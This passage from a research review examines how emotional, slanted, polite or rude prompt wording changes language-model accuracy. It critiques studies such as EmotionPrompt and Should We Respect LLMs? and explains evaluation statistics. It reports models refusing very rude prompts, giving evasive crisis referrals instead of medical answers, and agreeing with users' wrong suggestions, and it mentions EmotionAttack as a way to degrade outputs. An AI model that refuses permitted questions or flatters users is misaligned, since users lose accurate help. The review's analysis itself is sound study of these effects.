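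Slanted wording can change a model's answer even when the wording is unemotional and the prompt includes the evidence. In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, summaries of clinical trials and asked about the treatments in a positive form ("Does X work for Y?") and a negative one ("Does X not work for Y?"). Another model then judged what each reply concluded from the trials. A model's conclusions agreed 76.2% of the time when it answered the same positive question twice, and 72.0% when one question was positive and the other negative. The change in slant therefore raised disagreement by 4.2 percentage points, from 23.8% to 28.0%.

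Yun and colleagues measured consistency, not truth, so their result can't be subtracted from the drop that Gandhi and Gandhi found. Their result does show that a slanted question can change a model's conclusions even if the question isn't emotional. Rewriting economic prompts so that the user sounds angry, but still asks for a discussion of policies in 2024, would separate the effect of emotion from the effect of slant.

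### Supportive, threatening and political prompts

*Emotional Framing as a Control Channel*, a 2025 NeurIPS workshop paper, compares neutral, supportive and threatening prompts written to have the same factual content. Neutral prompts generally gave the most reliable replies. Supportive prompts made quality more variable, and threatening prompts even more so. This matches Gandhi and Gandhi's ranking. However, the grades combine accuracy with six other qualities, including depth, creativity and linguistic quality, so threatening prompts could lower a model's grade by making its replies duller but no less accurate.

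The effects in the workshop study also differed between models, so an average over five models may be misleading because a given tone could lower accuracy in some and raise it in others.

In *Impact of User Tonalities on Coding AI Model Performance and Behavior*, Jagannathan and Mirchandani (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, Qwen 3.5 and CodeGemma on programming requests with rude, polite, threatening, sarcastic and neutral wording. Neutral requests also had the highest average correctness score here, 5.88 on a scale from 1 to 10, and sarcasm lowered the score by 9.0%, or about half a point. This percentage is not directly comparable to the 8.4% drop for negative prompts, because it comes from a rating of code rather than a score for factual accuracy.

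*GPT, Emotions, and Facts* (2024), an earlier study, found the opposite effect. Knickrehm and Bauer asked GPT-4 political questions in neutral wording and with each of six core emotions, and emotional wording raised accuracy by 11.8% on average. Gandhi and Gandhi also tested GPT-4, among other models, so differences between older and newer models can't fully explain the disagreement.

The size of the gain depended on whether the true answer reflected well on the Democrats or the Republicans. Knickrehm and Bauer suggest that emotional language may introduce or worsen political bias. If it only made GPT-4 more careful, the party shouldn't matter. A model that leans towards one party's claims will be right more often when the truth favours that party and less often when it doesn't. The average gain of 11.8% would then depend partly on the mix of questions, and a different set of political facts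 could give a smaller gain or even a loss. The result is now mostly of historical interest because GPT-4 is so old, but it is a good reason not to assume that emotional prompts always lower accuracy.

### Medical answers to worried patients

The most direct way to test the figures from Gandhi and Gandhi would be to ask the same open-ended questions in each tone, split every reply into claims and check each one. No study in this area does all of that, but several from 2026 come fairly close by testing medical answers, where frightened users are common and experts can judge the replies.

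In *Disentangling Prompt Element Level Risk Factors for Hallucinations and Omissions*, Ni, Qadir and colleagues (2026) checked long answers about mental health for false content. They used GPT-4o to write 2,075 questions from random combinations of a user's background, a topic, a situation and up to two of twelve tones, such as anxious, hopeless or angry. Llama 3.3 answered them. Three annotators marked each reply for incorrect or invented clinical content, and senior experts settled disagreements. The reviewers found such content in 6.5% of replies.

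In a statistical model trained to predict these failures, a "confused" tone was associated with a higher risk of false content, and "guilty", "ashamed" and "numb" with a lower one. But confused users may simply have had more complicated situations, so Ni and colleagues paired replies that contained false content with replies that didn't, matching them on similar users, topics and situations. No tone was significantly more common among the failures. When they instead matched on user, topic and tone, the failures had longer prompts that were harder to read, at a school grade level of 12.7 compared with 10.1.

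This is evidence against a large effect of tone but not against a moderate one. The comparison of length and reading level used 76 pairs, so a tone found in 13% of prompts, as "anxious" was, would have to be about 11 percentage points more common among the failures to be statistically significant. GPT-4o also wrote each question separately, so the questions were not paired by tone. In their abstract, Ni and colleagues name tone as one of the factors most consistently associated with failure, which goes further than their matched comparison supports.

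The subject of the question made a clearer difference. False content appeared in 10.9% of replies about specific medications and in none of the 98 replies about administrative and legal matters. Omissions appeared in 13.2% of all replies, twice the rate of false content, and in 36.2% of replies to questions about crisis and suicide. Factual precision does not measure omissions, although leaving out a crisis line can do more harm than getting a detail wrong.

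Shi and colleagues used paired questions. On medical questions that needed a written answer, GPT-4o graded 43% of Llama 3.1 8B's replies as correct when the prompt had no emotional sentence and 29% when one was added. The score of a DeepSeek model of similar size fell from 51% to 45%. Both models' scores also fell by 4 percentage points on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions with short free-text answers.

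Llama's score on the written medical questions probably fell partly because of the replies that referred users to crisis support instead of answering. Sentences expressing desperation lowered the score the most, which fits this explanation. A loss of medical knowledge doesn't seem to be the cause, since the emotional sentences raised Llama's accuracy on multiple-choice medical exam questions by 4 points. Each set had only 100 to 200 original questions, so the drops of 4 to 6 points could be partly chance, but a 14-point drop is harder to attribute to chance.

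Much milder changes in wording also affected medical advice in *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), by Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues. They used messages that patients had posted on Reddit and messages written for model cancer patients. They made "colorful" versions by adding words such as "really" and "very", and uncertain versions by adding words such as "maybe" and "I think". Five models then decided whether each patient should stay at home, see a clinician in person, or have a test or referral. The correct decision was the one that at least two of three physicians had made on the original message.

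GPT-4o's accuracy started at 91.7%, slightly above the 90.5% of individual physicians, and fell by 10.1 percentage points with colourful wording. Some of the paper's other comparisons use a baseline that includes exam-style cases, which were not rewritten in different tones. Gourabathina and colleagues therefore also compared identical sets of cases, keeping only those in which the physicians' majority decision was the same for both wordings. On these cases, GPT-4o's accuracy on whether the patient should come in still fell from 96.0% to 86.6% when the patient sounded uncertain, and Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy on home care fell from 78.5% to 67.1% with colourful wording.

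Those are some of the larger drops. On average, GPT-4o lost 3.6 points, MedGemma-27B lost 1.3, and DeepSeek-R1-32B lost 14.2. These averages cover all three decisions, both tones, and two versions that changed or removed the patient's gender.

It is debatable how much of this is an effect of emotion, since a patient whose arm "really" hurts may be in more pain. The physicians' majority decision also changed in 9 to 27% of the comparisons that changed tone, though some of those changes must be ordinary disagreement between doctors. The models' mistakes also leaned towards unnecessary care, and telling an emphatic patient to come in when most doctors wouldn't is poor triage rather than a false statement about medicine.

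The newest models in these medical studies gave steadier advice. *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations* (Narayan, Mariajoseph and colleagues, 2026) used 67 real cases of unruptured brain aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery that may burst. In each case, a team of specialists had decided whether to operate or monitor the patient. The researchers rewrote each case in the patient's voice in three versions, one without emotion, one ending with a statement of anxiety about treatment, and one ending with a statement of anxiety about going untreated. They gave each model each version five times and took the most common recommendation.

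The table shows how often the models' answers agreed with the specialists'. The first figure uses Narayan and colleagues' method of excluding cases in which the model gave no definite answer. The second counts those cases as failures to agree.

| Model | No emotion | Anxious about treatment | Anxious about no treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% / 73.1% | 74.2% / 73.1% | 75.4% / 68.7% |
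| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.6% / 70.1% | 77.8% / 62.7% | 80.0% / 71.6% |
| ChatGPT-5.4 | 74.6% / 74.6% | 72.7% / 71.6% | 73.1% / 73.1% |

When patients were anxious about treatment, Claude gave non-committal replies in 13 cases, up from 4 without emotion. Its agreement with the specialists rises by 3 points if these replies are excluded and falls by 7 if they are counted as failures. People could disagree about whether non-committal replies are worse advice, since specialists find these decisions finely balanced. None of the models did much better than a rule of never operating, which would have matched the specialists in 73.1% of cases.

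Anxiety changed the style of some replies far more than it changed their agreement with the specialists. When the patient feared going untreated, 85% of Gemini's replies opened with sympathy, compared with 40% when the patient feared treatment. Excluding non-committal replies, its agreement with the specialists differed by only about one point between the two conditions.

Narayan and colleagues also examined the 28 cases in which anxiety changed a model's choice between watching the aneurysm, inserting coils through a blood vessel and clipping it in open surgery. The models switched to the specialists' choice in 10 cases and to another option in 18. The researchers interpret this as anxiety moving the models away from expert opinion. If changes in both directions were equally likely, an imbalance at least this large would still occur nearly one time in five. The 18 also include changes from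 one wrong option to another, so that count overstates how often anxiety turned good advice into bad.

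## Emotional sentences added to questions with a known answer

Questions with a known answer avoid most of the scoring problems of open-ended ones. They are also easy to mark, so the bigger tests include thousands of them. Two early studies reported that emotional sentences made models much more accurate. Most of the larger, later studies have found that accuracy rose or fell by about a percentage point.

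### Early reports of large gains

Li and colleagues started this line of work in 2023 with a method called EmotionPrompt. They wrote eleven sentences based on psychological theories of motivation and added them one at a time to the end of a prompt. Some raised the stakes, such as "This is very important to my career", and some were encouraging, such as "Believe in your abilities and strive for excellence." They tested six models, from the small Flan-T5-Large up to GPT-4, on 45 tasks. The tasks came from Instruction Induction, a collection of simple tasks such as picking the larger of two animals, and from BIG-Bench, which is much harder. They reported relative improvements of 8.00% on Instruction Induction and 115% on BIG-Bench.

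A year later, *NegativePrompt* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested discouraging sentences on the same 45 tasks. Its ten sentences included "Perhaps this task is just beyond your skill set" and "Everyone else managed to do it; why can't you?" The paper reported improvements of 12.89% on Instruction Induction and 46.25% on BIG-Bench. Two of the researchers had also worked on EmotionPrompt.

All four percentages are for the best-scoring sentences. Both papers also give the average over all the sentences, which is usually much closer to the score with no emotional sentence. The table shows the results for human-written instructions. Instruction Induction scores are percentages of correct answers. On BIG-Bench, 0 means random guessing and 100 means human expert level.

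| Test | No emotional sentence | Average sentence | Best sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EmotionPrompt, Instruction Induction | 51.65 | 51.98 | 55.24 |
| EmotionPrompt, Instruction Induction with five worked examples | 47.97 | 50.02 | 52.40 |
| EmotionPrompt, BIG-Bench | 10.16 | 10.61 | 11.92 |
| NegativePrompt, Instruction Induction | 56.08 | 54.37 | 62.03 |
| NegativePrompt, Instruction Induction with five worked examples | 59.47 | 64.15 | 67.62 |
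| NegativePrompt, BIG-Bench | 14.31 | 14.96 | 18.37 |

The 115% figure matches the average of two relative gains for the best emotional sentence, not any single gain in the table. With human-written instructions, the BIG-Bench score rose from 10.16 to 11.92, or 17%. With program-generated instructions, it rose from 2.39 to 7.47, or 213%. A score of 2.39 is barely better than guessing, so five extra points more than triple it, but 7.47 is still below the 10.16 scored with human-written instructions and no emotional sentence. The other three percentages match averages of the same kind.

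Picking the best of eleven sentences after seeing the scores produces a gain even if none of the sentences has any effect. If each sentence's score on a task varies by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of eleven will be about 3.2 points too high on average. This is close to the 3.6 points that the best EmotionPrompt sentence gained on Instruction Induction. GPT-4, the strongest model in the study, scored 80.75 on those tasks with no emotional sentence and an average of 78.96 across the emotional sentences.

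Selection doesn't explain all the gains. When the prompt also contained five worked examples, the average encouraging sentence raised the score by 2.1 points and the average discouraging one by 4.7, and every model improved. The average sentence also raised the very low BIG-Bench scores for program-generated instructions. But encouragement and discouragement both helped in these cases, so the feeling is probably not the cause. The EmotionPrompt study also tested an unemotional sentence, "Let's think step by step", which lowered the score with worked examples from 47.97 to 46.15. But that sentence tells the model how to answer, so the comparison doesn't show whether a neutral remark would have worked as well as the emotional ones.

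Some of the sentences are also instructions. One of the eleven in EmotionPrompt only asks for a confidence score. The one that did best on BIG-Bench asks for a confidence score and a short explanation, and adds that the task is vital to the user's career. If a model does better after reading it, the improvement may come from the request for an explanation.

Both teams also used TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. With EmotionPrompt, ChatGPT's share of true replies rose from 75% to an average of 80%, and ten of the eleven emotional sentences raised it. Its share of informative replies also rose, from 53% to 68%, so it wasn't just avoiding the questions. Of the other two models, Vicuna-13b's share of informative replies fell from 32% to 5% on average, and Flan-T5-Large was no more truthful than before.

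With NegativePrompt, ChatGPT's share of true replies rose from 72% to an average of 74%, and its share of informative replies fell from 34% to 31%. The two papers also report different results for the models on questions without emotional sentences. Vicuna-13b gave true replies to 77% of these questions in the EmotionPrompt study and 39% in the NegativePrompt study. The set-up or the marking must have differed, and that difference affected the share of true replies far more than the average emotional sentence did.

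*The Good, The Bad, and Why* reported both gains and losses. It introduced EmotionAttack, which uses emotional additions to make a model do worse, and these lowered scores. In *NegativePrompt*, however, discouraging sentences raised some scores, so whether emotional additions help or hurt must depend on the wording, the models or the tasks.

### An attempt to repeat the gains

Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024), in *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, tested whether EmotionPrompt works on other questions and newer models. They had noticed that many questions in standard test sets contain mistakes or make no sense, so they hand-picked 150 sound ones from each of five reasoning tests. They gave these 750 questions to six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, with and without a randomly chosen EmotionPrompt sentence. They left out "Are you sure?"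 because models tended to reply to it instead of solving the problem.

Accuracy rose by 1%, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about three times in four. The biggest gain for any model on any of the five tests was 8.7%, for Llama 3 8B on common-sense questions, and that wasn't statistically significant either. Vaugrante and colleagues also calculated the average gain from the original EmotionPrompt results. Using the scores for human-written instructions, they got 4.42% on BIG-Bench instead of 115%.

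"Let's think step by step", probably the best-known prompting technique, also made no overall difference in this test. Vaugrante and colleagues point out that recent models often reason through a problem without being told to. They may not need encouragement either, in which case the early gains could have been real for 2023 models even though encouragement no longer helps. The test could detect some effects of wording, since repeating the question significantly raised the accuracy of both Llama 3 models.

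### Six emotions on six kinds of question

Zhao and colleagues ran the most varied test of emotional sentences, with six emotions and six sets of questions. The sets cover school mathematics (GSM8K), medical exams (MedQA), difficult general reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard), yes-or-no questions about a short passage (BoolQ), common sense (OpenBookQA) and everyday social situations (SocialIQA). The main test used Qwen3-14B, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3.2.

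The emotional sentences sound more like what real users write than those in EmotionPrompt do. For example, one common-sense question is about how a person could save money for a vacation. The sad version starts with "I feel like crying over this mess", and the angry one starts with "I can't freaking believe we're even discussing this nonsense!"

Most changes in accuracy were close to zero. Accuracy was most stable on the mathematics and medical questions. OpenBookQA showed the clearest tendency towards small losses, and particular emotions sometimes lowered a model's score on BIG-Bench Hard. No emotion consistently raised or lowered accuracy.

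Accuracy varied most on the social questions, where the same emotion could raise one model's accuracy and lower another's. Zhao and colleagues suggest that an emotional sentence interferes more when the question is itself about people's intentions and feelings. If a question asks how a man will feel after missing his train, a model might treat "I'm seriously freaking out" as information about the man. The same sentence is much more clearly irrelevant to an arithmetic problem.

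A weak effect could mean that the emotion was too mild, so Zhao and colleagues also varied its strength on the medical questions. They compared "I am afraid", "I am very afraid" and "I am extremely afraid", and did the same for the other five emotions. Some models lost slightly more accuracy as the wording got stronger, but others stayed level or recovered. Even the strongest sentences are rather stiff, though, and more polite than what extremely angry people usually write to a chatbot.

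They then checked whether it mattered that a language model had written the emotional sentences. Four graduate students wrote their own for 250 medical questions, 219 of which had an answer usable for marking. The students' sentences were calmer than the model's. For a medical ethics question, a student's angry sentence was "I'm frustrated by this ethical dilemma in medical practice", while GPT-4o wrote "I am absolutely furious about this situation!" Qwen3-14B scored about the same with both kinds of sentence, and neither kind consistently gave higher scores. With 219 questions, each score has a standard error of about 3 points, so this comparison could easily miss a difference of a point or two.

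### Moving the sentence and rewording the question

On GSM8K, Zhao and colleagues also moved the emotional sentence to the middle or end of the problem and, in a separate condition, paraphrased the problem. They added a fourth model, GPT-OSS, for this test. The table shows the change from the original wording in percentage points, averaged over the four models.

| Emotion | Sentence before | Sentence in the middle | Sentence after | Problem reworded |
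|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | +0.2 | 0.0 | −0.3 | −1.8 |
| Anger | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.5 | −2.0 |
| Sadness | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.5 | −3.1 |
| Disgust | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.4 | −3.2 |
| Fear | −0.4 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −3.3 |
| Surprise | −0.5 | −0.1 | −0.5 | −7.4 |

The position of the emotional sentence hardly mattered. Across all 72 combinations of model, emotion and position, accuracy stayed between 1.8 points below and 0.7 points above the original. Rewording the problems to sound emotional lowered accuracy in all 24 cases. DeepSeek, for example, scored 94.97% on the original problems, 94.62% with a surprised sentence in front, and 88.36% when the problems were reworded to sound surprised.

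Oddly, surprise lowered accuracy much more than anger or fear did. Rewriting a problem to sound surprised may cast doubt on its facts ("Wait, she sold how many?") and make it harder to tell what the numbers are. The rewriting may also have changed the correct answers to some problems, and Zhao and colleagues don't report checking for this. The four models lost similar amounts, between 6.6 and 7.8 points, which would be expected if they all got the same faulty problems wrong.

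Dokme and colleagues, who did check their rewrites, found that accuracy fell by 2 to 10 points, a drop that faulty problems can't explain. When they had their rewriting models turn the emotional problems back into neutral language, most of the lost accuracy came back. If a number had been missing from the emotional version, it would also have been missing from the neutral version made from it. So most of the emotional problems must have still contained the information needed to solve them, and the emotional wording made it harder to use.

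Stronger emotion also did more harm in these rewrites than in the single sentences that Zhao and colleagues tested. When Dokme and colleagues made their rewriting model express emotion more strongly, the drop in accuracy grew from 2.8 to 17.5 points, counting only problems whose mathematics was still intact. The strongest settings also corrupted the mathematics in many problems, so the researchers used mild settings for their main results.

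Emotion therefore seems to reduce accuracy more when it is expressed throughout the question than when it is confined to a separate sentence. Outside the laboratory, an annoyed person is unlikely to write one angry sentence and then a neutral question. Tests that only add a sentence probably underestimate the effect on messages that mix the complaint with the question.

### Choosing an emotion for each question

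Zhao and colleagues noticed that an average change near zero can hide gains on some questions and losses on others, so they built EmotionRL, a system that picks an emotion for each question. The language model stays the same, and a much smaller network picks the emotion.

To train the network, they first put each training question to the language model six times, once with each emotion, and recorded whether the answer was correct. They then gave each emotion a weight:

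wₖ = exp(rₖ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(rⱼ / τ)

Here rₖ is 1 if the model answered correctly with emotion k and 0 if it didn't, and the sum runs over all six emotions. The setting τ controls how strongly the weights favour the emotions that led to correct answers, and Zhao and colleagues set it to 1. They also subtract the average of the six results from each r, but this doesn't change the weights. If the model was right with fear and sadness and wrong with the other four emotions, fear and sadness get a weight of 0.29 each and the others get 0.11 each.

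The small network receives a numerical summary of the question's meaning and learns to predict these weights. For a new question, the system adds the sentence for the emotion with the highest predicted weight, and the language model answers once. If the model was right with all six emotions on a training question, or wrong with all six, each emotion gets a weight of one sixth, and the question doesn't help the network learn which emotion works best. Since emotion changed few answers on most of these tests, the network had to learn from a small share of the questions.

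Zhao and colleagues tried EmotionRL on five sets of questions, and on all five it did at least as well as the average fixed emotion. They left out BIG-Bench Hard because it has no standard training questions. They describe the gains as modest and conclude that the varying effects of emotion are not just noise. The test supports this conclusion because the network had never seen the test questions, so it can't have memorised which emotion worked for each one.

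But the average fixed emotion is easy to beat. If sadness works slightly better than the other emotions on medical questions, a network that always picks sadness will beat the average without adapting its choice. A harder test would compare EmotionRL with the best single emotion for each set, chosen on the training questions. Another useful test would repeat the experiment with six emotion-free sentences, such as remarks about the weather. If choosing among those gave the same gain, the benefit would come from varying the prompt, not from emotion.

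EmotionRL also isn't evidence that users would get better answers by being more emotional. The system selects the emotion predicted to work for each question, whereas a user's emotion isn't selected to suit the question. It also adds emotion to every question, because it has no option to leave one unchanged.

### Positive and negative wording on newer models

Joshi and colleagues designed *Sticks and Stones* to determine whether positive or negative wording does more harm. One theory holds that praise makes a model less accurate by encouraging it to please the user, and another that threats do, much as stress makes people less accurate. The theories predict opposite results, so Joshi and colleagues wrote down four hypotheses before collecting data.

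Five leading models from 2026 answered questions from four reasoning tests, in positive, negative and neutral wording. The emotional versions came in three strengths. Of the 28,000 trials, 12,000 were positive, 12,000 negative and 4,000 neutral. Each question appeared in every tone, which was important because about half of the variation in the results came from differences between the questions.

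Accuracy with positive and negative wording differed by only 0.04 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.34 to +0.42). Two other statistical methods gave the same estimate. Joshi and colleagues note that earlier work on each theory had reported effects of 2 to 5 points on similar tasks, which this interval rules out. The two harms could both be real and cancel out, but only if they were almost the same size.

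The comparison with neutral wording is less clear. The models answered 88.9% of the neutral questions correctly and scored 1.3 to 1.4 percentage points lower with either kind of emotion, or about one extra mistake in every 75 questions. Taken alone, a drop like this would have a p-value of about 0.02, meaning that chance would produce one at least as large about 2% of the time. But testing several hypotheses makes a fluke more likely, so Joshi and colleagues applied the Holm method, which raises the p-values according to the number of tests. The corrected value was about 0.06, just above the usual limit of 0.05.

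Accuracy therefore probably drops by about a point, but this is not established. Emotion may not be the cause, since a later exploratory test with an emotion-free distractor suggested that any irrelevant text could have a similar effect.

Small samples help to explain the early claims. Joshi and colleagues report that the EmotionPrompt study based its estimates on 13 to 20 questions, while their own test used 200 to 1,319 in each condition. With 20 questions, one lucky answer changes the score by 5 percentage points.

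Patel, Liang and colleagues (2026) reported in *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity in Shaping Large Language Model Behavior* that positive emotion improved accuracy. They added sentences expressing joy, encouragement, anger or insecurity to factual questions for GPT-4o mini. People wrote some of the sentences, and GPT-4o mini generated 415 more. Accuracy rose by up to 2.2% with encouragement and 1.8% with joy, fell by 0.1% with anger, and hardly changed with insecurity.

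These changes are smaller than the differences between the study's baselines. The model's accuracy with no emotional sentence should be about the same whichever emotion is tested next, but it ranged from 89% to 93%. The baselines for joy and encouragement were the lowest, which left more room for improvement. With the emotional sentences added, answers to the positive prompts were slightly less accurate on average (91.5%) than answers to the negative ones (92.2%). Patel and colleagues didn't run significance tests, and they acknowledge that such small differences may mean nothing.

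Their questions also measure both what a model knows and how readily it agrees with the user. In one, the user asks which element is missing from a list of those in sodium bicarbonate and tentatively suggests nitrogen. The answer is hydrogen. A model that knows this can still go along with the user, so a change in score could come from a change in how agreeable the model is.

### Larger changes in small models

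Several of the larger changes come from small models. In *Bidirectional Emotional Influence in Human–LLM Interaction* (2025), Gozzi and Fallucchi tested five models small enough to run on an ordinary computer (3 to 9 billion parameters). They used tasks from SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, and wrote the instructions in a joyful, angry, fearful or flat tone. The models scored up to 4.48 percentage points lower with angry or fearful instructions than with joyful or flat ones, and did about equally well with those two. This fits the idea that negative emotion does more harm than positive emotion, at least in models of this size.

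Shi and colleagues tested a wider range of abilities with EmoFact, their set of 13,312 emotional versions of 1,664 questions. The table shows the scores of two 8-billion-parameter models with and without an emotional sentence. The scores with the sentence are averages over four emotions and two positions.

| What the questions test | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek-R1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 69% → 65% | 49% → 45% |
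| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 72% → 72% | 80% → 82% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 44% → 55% | 83% → 77% |
| Logical reasoning (LogiQA) | 30% → 30% | 52% → 50% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 51% → 49% | 78% → 75% |
| Medical exams, multiple choice (MedQA) | 61% → 65% | 70% → 67% |
| Medical reasoning, written answers | 43% → 29% | 51% → 45% |
| Honesty under pressure (MASK) | 36% → 47% | 62% → 71% |
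| Not giving in to the user's opinion | 6.0% → 7.9% | 7.0% → 7.5% |
| Safe replies to harmful requests | 83% → 82% | 85% → 90% |

Shi and colleagues also tested four versions of these models that they had trained further, two to be warm in every reply and two to match their tone to the subject. On TriviaQA, the plainest test of factual knowledge here, each of the six models' scores either stayed the same or fell by up to 5 points when emotional sentences were added. The effect was larger on the written medical questions, where scores fell in five of the six models, with the largest drop, 14 points, in the original Llama.

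Llama's 11-point gain in mathematics probably has little to do with emotion. In a separate test, Shi and colleagues told Llama to be warm and empathetic, and its score on the same kind of problem rose from 39% to 65%. They think the detailed instructions helped it organise its reasoning. If so, Llama wasn't using all of its ability on the plain questions, and an emotional sentence may have raised its score in the same way. DeepSeek started from a much higher score and lost 6 points.

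Honesty improved by 5 to 24 points in all six models on MASK, a test that first records what a model believes and then pressures it to say something else. Shi and colleagues suggest that an emotional user makes the model more careful, so that it puts honest help ahead of agreement. But a model that avoids the question doesn't contradict its beliefs, so part of the gain could come from evasive replies, like the referrals to crisis support that lowered Llama's score on the medical questions.

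The results for particular emotions are compatible with that explanation. Desperate sentences produced the largest honesty gains in all three versions of Llama and the largest losses on written medical questions in two of them. Happy sentences generally did the least damage to accuracy, but they made the models less careful about harmful requests, and the original Llama's share of safe replies fell by 6.5 points. Angry and desperate sentences raised the DeepSeek models' share of safe replies by 4 to 7.5 points.

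The position of the emotional sentence mattered more here than it did for Zhao and colleagues. Shi and colleagues trained a version of Llama to match its tone to the subject. Its honesty score rose by 36.8 points when the sentence came after the question and by 12.0 when it came before. Its reasoning scores fell more when the sentence came last, by 6.9 points instead of 3.1 in mathematics and by 5.3 instead of 2.0 on written medical questions. The scores of the DeepSeek version trained the same way changed by no more than 3 points on either task, wherever the sentence was.

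Model size may explain the difference from Zhao and colleagues' results. Their models ranged from 14 billion to several hundred billion parameters and had baseline scores of about 94 to 95% on the same mathematics problems. Shi and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to larger models or to the leading commercial ones, which they didn't test with emotional questions.

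## Polite, rude and threatening wording

Users can choose how polite to be, so any reliable effect of politeness on accuracy would be easy to exploit. An early study found that rudeness made some models perform much worse. In 2025, a small but widely reported study found that it made ChatGPT perform better. Larger tests since then have mostly found small effects that vary by model.

### Rudeness and older models

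Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Should We Respect LLMs?*, expected models to copy people's tendency to cooperate less with someone who insults them. They wrote prompts at eight levels of politeness in English, Chinese and Japanese, and native speakers ranked the prompts to confirm the order. The rudest English prompt included "Answer this question you scumbag!" The English test used 5,700 four-choice exam questions from MMLU, a collection covering 57 subjects. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at six of the eight levels. The last column is for Llama 2 before its makers trained it to follow instructions and give replies that people prefer.

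| Politeness | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama 2 70B | Llama 2 70B, untrained for chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (most polite) | 60.0 | 75.8 | 55.1 | 54.7 |
| 6 | 58.0 | 78.6 | 52.2 | 54.8 |
| 4 | 57.9 | 79.1 | 51.7 | 52.3 |
| 3 | 59.4 | 73.9 | 49.0 | 53.5 |
| 2 | 57.1 | 76.6 | 51.3 | 54.1 |
| 1 (rudest) | 51.9 | 76.5 | 28.4 | 51.2 |

The drops of 8 points for GPT-3.5 and 27 points for Llama 2 are too large to be due to chance across 5,700 questions. But most of each drop came from the single rudest prompt. Between politeness levels 8 and 2, GPT-3.5's score fell by only 3 points and Llama 2's by 4.

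Llama 2's score of 28.4% is close to the 25% expected from guessing. The model may have refused to answer, which counts as an error. It is unlikely to have lost its knowledge of 57 subjects because of an insult. In another part of the study, which tested for stereotypes, Yin and colleagues found that Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 often refused very rude prompts. The version of Llama 2 without chat training lost only 3.5 points between the most polite and the rudest prompt, which also suggests that the model learned this reaction in chat training.

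GPT-4 did slightly better with the rudest prompt than with the most polite one. Its largest gap, 5.2 points, was between adjacent politeness levels, 3 and 4. Each level had only one wording, so this gap probably reflects a difference between those two prompts other than politeness.

The results differed again in other languages. In Japanese, GPT-3.5 scored highest at the second-rudest level (52.0%) and lowest at the rudest (44.8%). In Chinese, ChatGLM3 did about equally well at the politest and rudest levels. *No Universal Courtesy* (Mehta, Saxena and Chhikara, 2026), a later study of three languages, also concluded that the effects of politeness depend on the language and the model, but it rated qualities such as clarity and depth, not whether the answers were true.

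### The claim that rudeness helps

In October 2025, Dobariya and Kumar reported that ChatGPT-4o answered more questions correctly when the prompts were rude. They used ChatGPT's research tool to write 50 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, history and science, along with the answers. They put a polite or rude phrase before each question, or nothing for the neutral version, and told the model to reply with only a letter. They ran the test ten times in each tone.

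Accuracy rose steadily from 80.8% for very polite prompts to 84.8% for very rude ones. Newspapers and magazines reported the result, including Fortune in *Being mean to ChatGPT can boost its accuracy*.

In February 2026, Dobariya and Kumar ran the 50-question test on ChatGPT-4o again, with ten new runs in each tone.

| Tone | October 2025 paper | February 2026 rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Very polite | 80.8% | 82.2% |
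| Polite | 81.4% | 81.8% |
| Neutral | 82.2% | 80.4% |
| Rude | 82.8% | 80.6% |
| Very rude | 84.8% | 82.6% |

The advantage of very rude over very polite prompts shrank from 4 points to 0.4. The neutral prompt fell from the middle of the ranking to the bottom, and the rude prompt from second to fourth.

Very polite prompts did significantly worse than neutral ones in 2025 (p = 0.002) but significantly better in 2026 (p = 0.023). These findings can't both be true of ChatGPT-4o in general, so it matters what the tests measured.

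### Why ten runs of 50 questions are not 500 questions

On a 50-question test, each question is worth 2 percentage points, so the 4-point advantage in 2025 was a net gain of two questions. Suppose rudeness changed the outcome of four questions, three for the better and one for the worse. If each change were equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance five times out of eight.

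Dobariya and Kumar got much smaller p-values because they compared the ten runs with one another. The very polite prompts scored between 80% and 82% in every run and the very rude ones between 82% and 86%, so the difference looked highly consistent. But every run used the same 50 questions. Repeating them gives a more precise result for those questions, but adds little information about how tone affects accuracy on others.

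*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) distinguishes "prediction noise", the variation when a model answers the same question again, from "data noise", the error from testing on one set of questions and not another. Ten runs reduce prediction noise but not data noise, which matters to anyone who wants to know how the model will do on other questions.

The size of the data noise is easy to estimate. Ask N questions once in each tone and give each question a difference of +1 if only the rude version got a correct answer, −1 if only the polite version did, and 0 if the outcome was the same. If a share q of the questions change outcome, in about equal numbers each way, the 95% margin of error on the difference in accuracy is:

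margin = 1.96 × √(q / N)

If 10% of questions change outcome, the margin of error is 8.8 points for 50 questions, so a measured advantage of 4 points could mean anything from a 5-point loss to a 13-point gain. The margin falls to 1.7 points for 1,319 questions, the size of the GSM8K mathematics test, and to 1 point for about 3,800 questions.

Repeating the questions makes the margin somewhat smaller. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the error in a model's score when it answers each question several times, and the same reasoning works for a difference between two tones:

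margin = 1.96 × √((V + W / K) / N)

Here K is the number of runs, W is the variation from one reply to the next, and V is how much the real effect of tone varies between questions. Only W is divided by K. The table assumes V and W are both 0.05, so that their sum matches the 10% in the example above.

| Test | Replies in each tone | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 50 questions, asked once | 50 | 8.8 points |
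| 50 questions, asked 10 times | 500 | 6.5 points |
| 50 questions, asked any number of times | unlimited | at least 6.2 points |
| 500 questions, asked once | 500 | 2.8 points |
| 1,319 questions, asked once | 1,319 | 1.7 points |

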